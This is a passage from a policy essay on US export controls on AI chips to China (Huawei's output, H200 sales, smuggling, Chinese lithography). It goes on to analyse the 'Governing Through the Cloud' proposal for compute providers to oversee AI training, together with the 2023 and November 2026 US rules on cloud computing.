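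Supporters answer that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. He argued that China lacks the time, tools and know-how to make AI chips, and that looser controls would supply all three. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argued that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so computing power is the only advantage America has left to protect.

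The critics' argument is much stronger for chips than for the machines that make them. Selling Nvidia chips in China may take sales away from Huawei, but Chinese factories can use imported lithography machines to make Huawei's chips. The US could consistently allow sales of the chips and block sales of the machines.

### Huawei's output

The available estimates suggest that Huawei's production is not catching up, as it should be by now if the controls were rapidly strengthening the company. Estimates of its 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished AI chips, compared with 4 to 5 million from Nvidia. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would make about 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

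Chinese chips also lag in quality. McGuire found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and, on the companies' published plans, would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were weaker on paper than the one it already sold. McGuire suspected that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, was struggling to make good chips in quantity. Even Huawei's existing chips may rely heavily on Taiwanese manufacturing, because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for its AI processors in 2023 and 2024.

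Feith and McGuire both argue for strict controls, but the gap in their figures is so large that even a big error would not close it. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. Huang's forecast of a tight limit for the next few years has held so far.

He was right, but his reasoning was slightly off. He expected China to get by on machines it had already imported, but Feith reported that it was still buying enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment in 2026, from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American firms shipping from abroad. The limit held despite large gaps in the export controls on that equipment.

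### Washington sells and Beijing refuses

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. These approvals tried out the remedy the critics had proposed.

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS would judge each application to sell H200 chips to China individually instead of presuming refusal. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The seller had to show that the processing power it sent to China was less than half of what it shipped to American customers, that the sales would not delay American orders, and that no military or other prohibited user would get access. A separate 25 per cent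 tariff applied as the chips passed through the United States. The rule comes closer than the 2023 limits to Huang's idea of targeting harmful uses because approval depends partly on who will use the chips and how, but American officials would have trouble verifying this inside China.

Few of the chips reached China, mostly because Beijing restricted them. Chinese customs stopped clearing them in January, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*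 (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips that month without explaining why, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them in its latest quarter.

The Hong Kong stockpile is very large by Chinese standards. McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 is one million. DeepSeek researchers found that Huawei's best chip performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, which has about the same processing power as an H200. If all million chips were that good, together they would match the processing power of about 600,000 H200s.

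McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That looks less likely now that Beijing has held back the better chips too, though it may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, the US can't do much to stop it by selling chips. Critics can reply that China decided not to depend on American suppliers because of the controls. They may be right about 2022, but selling chips now wouldn't necessarily reverse that decision.

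### Subsidiaries abroad and smuggling

Chinese companies had other ways to get American chips. The 2023 requirement for licences to sell to their foreign subsidiaries became part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it. Feith concluded that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore had apparently been able for months to buy servers full of Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a licence.

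Huang had called for the controls to be revised constantly, but in this case a revision created the gap. Another rule in November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restricted the remote rental of chips to Chinese companies and, because of the risk of diversion, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

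Smuggling has grown far beyond Huang's estimate. In 2024 he estimated that tens of thousands of banned A100s and H100s, worth close to $1 billion, had reached China, but warned that the figure was very uncertain. Feith cited an independent estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Huang may have been about right for 2024, but anyone who used his figure later would have badly underestimated Chinese labs.

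The export controls have kept China from making or openly buying enough advanced chips, but they have been much less effective at stopping it from getting them in other ways. This helps explain how Chinese models came within months of American ones while Huawei fell further behind Nvidia.

### Chinese lithography

The critics' best evidence comes from Chinese toolmakers. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, in July 2026. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first machines that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

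That forecast could still be right, because China's output of lithography machines is tiny. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put it at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. A prototype Chinese EUV machine had not yet made a chip.

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the prototype's reported performance fell far short of what a factory needs. The experts Jo consulted doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless.

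Huang had said that in 2030 or beyond, China could probably develop EUV or find another route to advanced chips if it made AI its top national priority and accepted the cost. Given the experts' doubts, 2030 looks too early for EUV. Another route is still possible, and Chinese-made DUV machines would help, since factories can use them to make 7-nanometre chips without waiting for a foreign export licence.

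## Cloud companies as regulators: "Governing Through the Cloud"

Export controls on chips have a gap, because a company can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. In March 2024 Huang and seven co-authors proposed that, since AI developers depend on rented chips, the companies that rent out the chips should help governments check whether developers follow the rules, much as banks help governments catch money launderers.

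"Governing Through the Cloud" (Heim et al.) lists its authors roughly by contribution and marks Huang as one of seven primary authors. Nothing shows who wrote which part, so the arguments can't be credited to Huang alone.

### Why go through the cloud?

Governments know little about how companies build frontier models and often have to rely on what the companies report. *Compute providers*, companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, know more, including how much each customer uses, so they can pick out the few customers who might be training a frontier model. Few developers can afford to build the data centres that a frontier model needs, so many rent from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A regulator could therefore oversee much of frontier development by dealing with a handful of firms.

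A cloud company can also cut off a customer almost at once, whereas officials have great difficulty recovering a chip that has already gone abroad. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider oversight through the cloud more precise and adaptable than export controls. They compare it to aviation, where airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

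As a *securer*, a compute provider protects its customers' models from theft. It needs guards, locks and firewalls, and it has to isolate customers who share its machines from one another. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. According to "Governing Through the Cloud", a careful provider and customer can together stop most opportunistic criminals, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. The paper suggests legal security standards like those for data centres that hold health or defence data.

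A *record keeper* stores information about who its customers are and how much computing power they use. Providers already do this for billing. If an AI system caused serious damage, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it. The provider would normally keep them private unless a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them.

A *verifier* checks what customers tell it. If a developer says it is training several small models, none large enough to report to the government, but its chips have spent months exchanging data as a single system, the provider has reason to doubt the claim and can ask for an explanation or alert the regulator. Verification also includes *know-your-customer checks*, which require the provider to establish who a customer is before serving them, as banks must. For the largest customers, "Governing Through the Cloud" points to the deeper checks banks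 make on risky clients, which can involve commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners.

An *enforcer* limits a customer's access to chips. It might refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or it might slow down a suspicious job, stop it or close the account. "Governing Through the Cloud" separates this role from verification, because a provider could cut someone off based on police intelligence, and a violation that the provider finds could lead to a fine instead. In the United States, enforcement on this scale would need new legal powers. The paper also calls for an appeals process, which seems essential when a mistaken shutdown could set a developer back by weeks.

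### What providers can and cannot see

The authors studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies about the information they collect.

| Information | Do providers already have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Barely or not at all |
| Power use, data traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by wasting computing power |
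| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, by wasting computing power |
| The customer's code and data | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

A provider can use the number of chips and the hours of use to estimate how much computing a customer has done. Power use and data traffic help show what kind of work it was. In 2024, large-scale training was distinctive because it ran tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchanged data with one another but little with the internet.

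Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, it was 95 per cent accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which should have been reported, software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of them. It would also flag about 50 jobs that did not need reporting, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are running and that staff follow up doubtful cases.

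Without looking at a customer's code and data, a provider can't tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. "Governing Through the Cloud" treats that kind of access as unacceptable, and its authors hope that *confidential computing* will eventually make it unnecessary. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area that can run a customer's program and prove one fact about it while keeping the rest secret. But nobody had fully validated this method for checking AI training in commercial use, and the paper calls for more research on it.

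### A large training run in numbers

In 2023 the US government chose 10^26 operations as the threshold above which developers had to report a training run. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The run then takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 90 days on about 32,000. Either would cost nearly $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. That looks too high, since by Nvidia's specifications about 38,000 should be enough at that utilisation, but a customer renting either number would be enormous.

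A provider would almost certainly notice such a customer from its billing records alone. Those records also show the most computing power a customer could have used on one model, which is the total it rented. If that total is far below 10^26, the provider can rule the customer out without looking at its work.

A customer that rents 100 chips for a month uses about 72,000 chip-hours, roughly a thousandth of the large run. Many companies and universities rent chips on that scale for ordinary reasons. But the same American policy set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and 100 chips can reach that in 29 days. The provider would see how many chips the customer used and for how long, but not whether the training data was biological.

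This is a serious limit, because Huang worried about biological design tools and hacking agents that need little computing power. "Governing Through the Cloud" acknowledges that its proposal works best against risks from large-scale training and use, and that governments need other rules alongside it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A competitor could work out how big a customer's next model will be from the customer's chip count and schedule, and some of the largest cloud companies sell AI models of their own. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as Europe's generally protect people more strictly than corporations. A provider could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending everything. Strict internal policies would limit who could see the data.

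This is a good answer for ordinary users, who would mostly fall outside the scheme. It is less reassuring for an AI developer that rents from a competitor, because the competitor would keep the records.

### Companies that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. When the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their cloud providers. In such cases the provider gains from the developer's success, so it has a reason to help the developer hide a violation.

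"Governing Through the Cloud" argues that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". It suggests whistleblower protections, direct inspections, licences for compute providers and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. A registry of chip sales could help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

These measures might work, but they remove much of the idea's appeal, because Google isn't saving the government much work if inspectors have to visit its data centres anyway. The objection is the most damaging to the proposal because it applies to many of the companies most likely to train a frontier model.

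### Splitting the work

A developer might divide a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, much as money launderers break up large deposits. Heim and colleagues think providers could share limited information to detect this, if competition law allowed it. Providers would also have to record how fast a customer was computing, since a high rate can reveal a large run before its total computation passes the threshold.

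"Governing Through the Cloud" adds that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each of them, and finding that many with enough chips would be very hard. This argument is convincing for a training run far over the threshold, but weaker for one only slightly over, which would need far fewer providers.

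### Thresholds that go out of date

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold. "Governing Through the Cloud" therefore recommends that regulators keep revising the threshold. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* likewise recommends a compute threshold that BIS could adjust.

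Lowering the threshold brings in more customers and undermines the claim that the rules affect only a few very large companies. "Governing Through the Cloud" also proposes using other signs of risk, such as the training data, the model's design and how far it can act without supervision. These would be more precise, but a provider can't see several of them.

### Why one country is not enough

American rules can drive customers to providers elsewhere, and renting from a foreign data centre is much easier than moving a factory. CSET pointed out that BIS has no jurisdiction over cloud companies outside the United States. Heim and colleagues agree that their scheme needs international support to last. Some governments might advertise light regulation to attract data centres, as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinationals.

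Allies may object too. Europe's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and requiring cloud providers to report on European customers could start another dispute. "Governing Through the Cloud" suggests that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with Washington.

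"Governing Through the Cloud" takes as its model the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries have a strong reason to follow the task force's standards because access to American banks depends partly on compliance. The United States and its allies could create a similar incentive by selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their data centres properly. The paper calls this a "club approach" and warns that it could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the club kept its lead in chips. That lead has lasted, but the scale of smuggling since then suggests that countries outside the club might get the chips anyway.

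China is the hardest case, partly because its 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help its intelligence agencies when told to. In 2022 the American government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Neither country has much reason to trust the other's cloud companies, so the companies' records alone couldn't verify the kind of agreement Huang wants.

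### The 2023 order and the rule that stalled

The paper uses Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as its main example. The order required AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. The 10,000-chip cluster was therefore too small to fall under the reporting rule, even though it could have trained a model that developers had to report.

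The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. According to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would also have let the government order the cloud companies to restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks.

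This went well beyond what Huang and his co-authors wanted, which was to check only customers capable of frontier training. It was also narrower in one way, because it left out American customers. Businesses had already warned BIS about high costs and customers leaving for foreign providers, and some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. The think tank ITIF shared the government's aim but thought the proposal would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The burden would also have fallen on small and medium-sized companies, which make up most of the membership of i2Coalition, an industry group that responded (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

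Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, removing the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks could have gone ahead because they rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in his first term. But *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the rule appears never to have taken effect.

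### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could meanwhile rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS decided in 2009 that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales was a small step towards closing this gap because it required safeguards on customer identity and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

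The larger change came on 16 November 2026, when BIS filed an interim final rule that took effect three days later. As BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A data centre abroad that starts serving such customers after it gets the chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

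The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for individual chips. Morrison Foerster note that this limit covers a single data centre or several that work as one, which makes it harder to avoid by spreading work across an operator's sites. About 760 H100s reach the limit. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than the 2023 order did. The limit also applies to computing capacity at any one time instead of the total for one training run, so it covers companies that run models as well as those that train them.

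BIS reaches foreign cloud companies through the American technology in their chips, which partly addresses CSET's point about jurisdiction. This resembles the club approach, except that the United States imposed the conditions alone. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This is close to the distinction Huang wanted to make between shopping apps and dangerous uses. A data centre can use the exemption safely only if it knows what its customer is running, which is much harder to check than the number of chips.

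### Which roles the law now imposes

American law now requires data centres abroad to act partly as verifiers and enforcers. They must investigate who owns their customers, and they need a licence or an exemption to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also amended its record-keeping regulations, but cloud companies still have no general duty to keep records of frontier training for regulators.

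Government support for the securer role has weakened. The AI Diffusion Rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the US government never enforced the rule and has now largely repealed it. In July 2026, Britain began directly supervising cloud companies that serve banks, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026), but the aim is to keep the financial system running, not to protect AI models.

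The new American duties concern who gets computing power, whereas Huang and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether developers were following safety rules. The November rule works through exports, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. It also doesn't require cloud companies to check American developers, however large their models.
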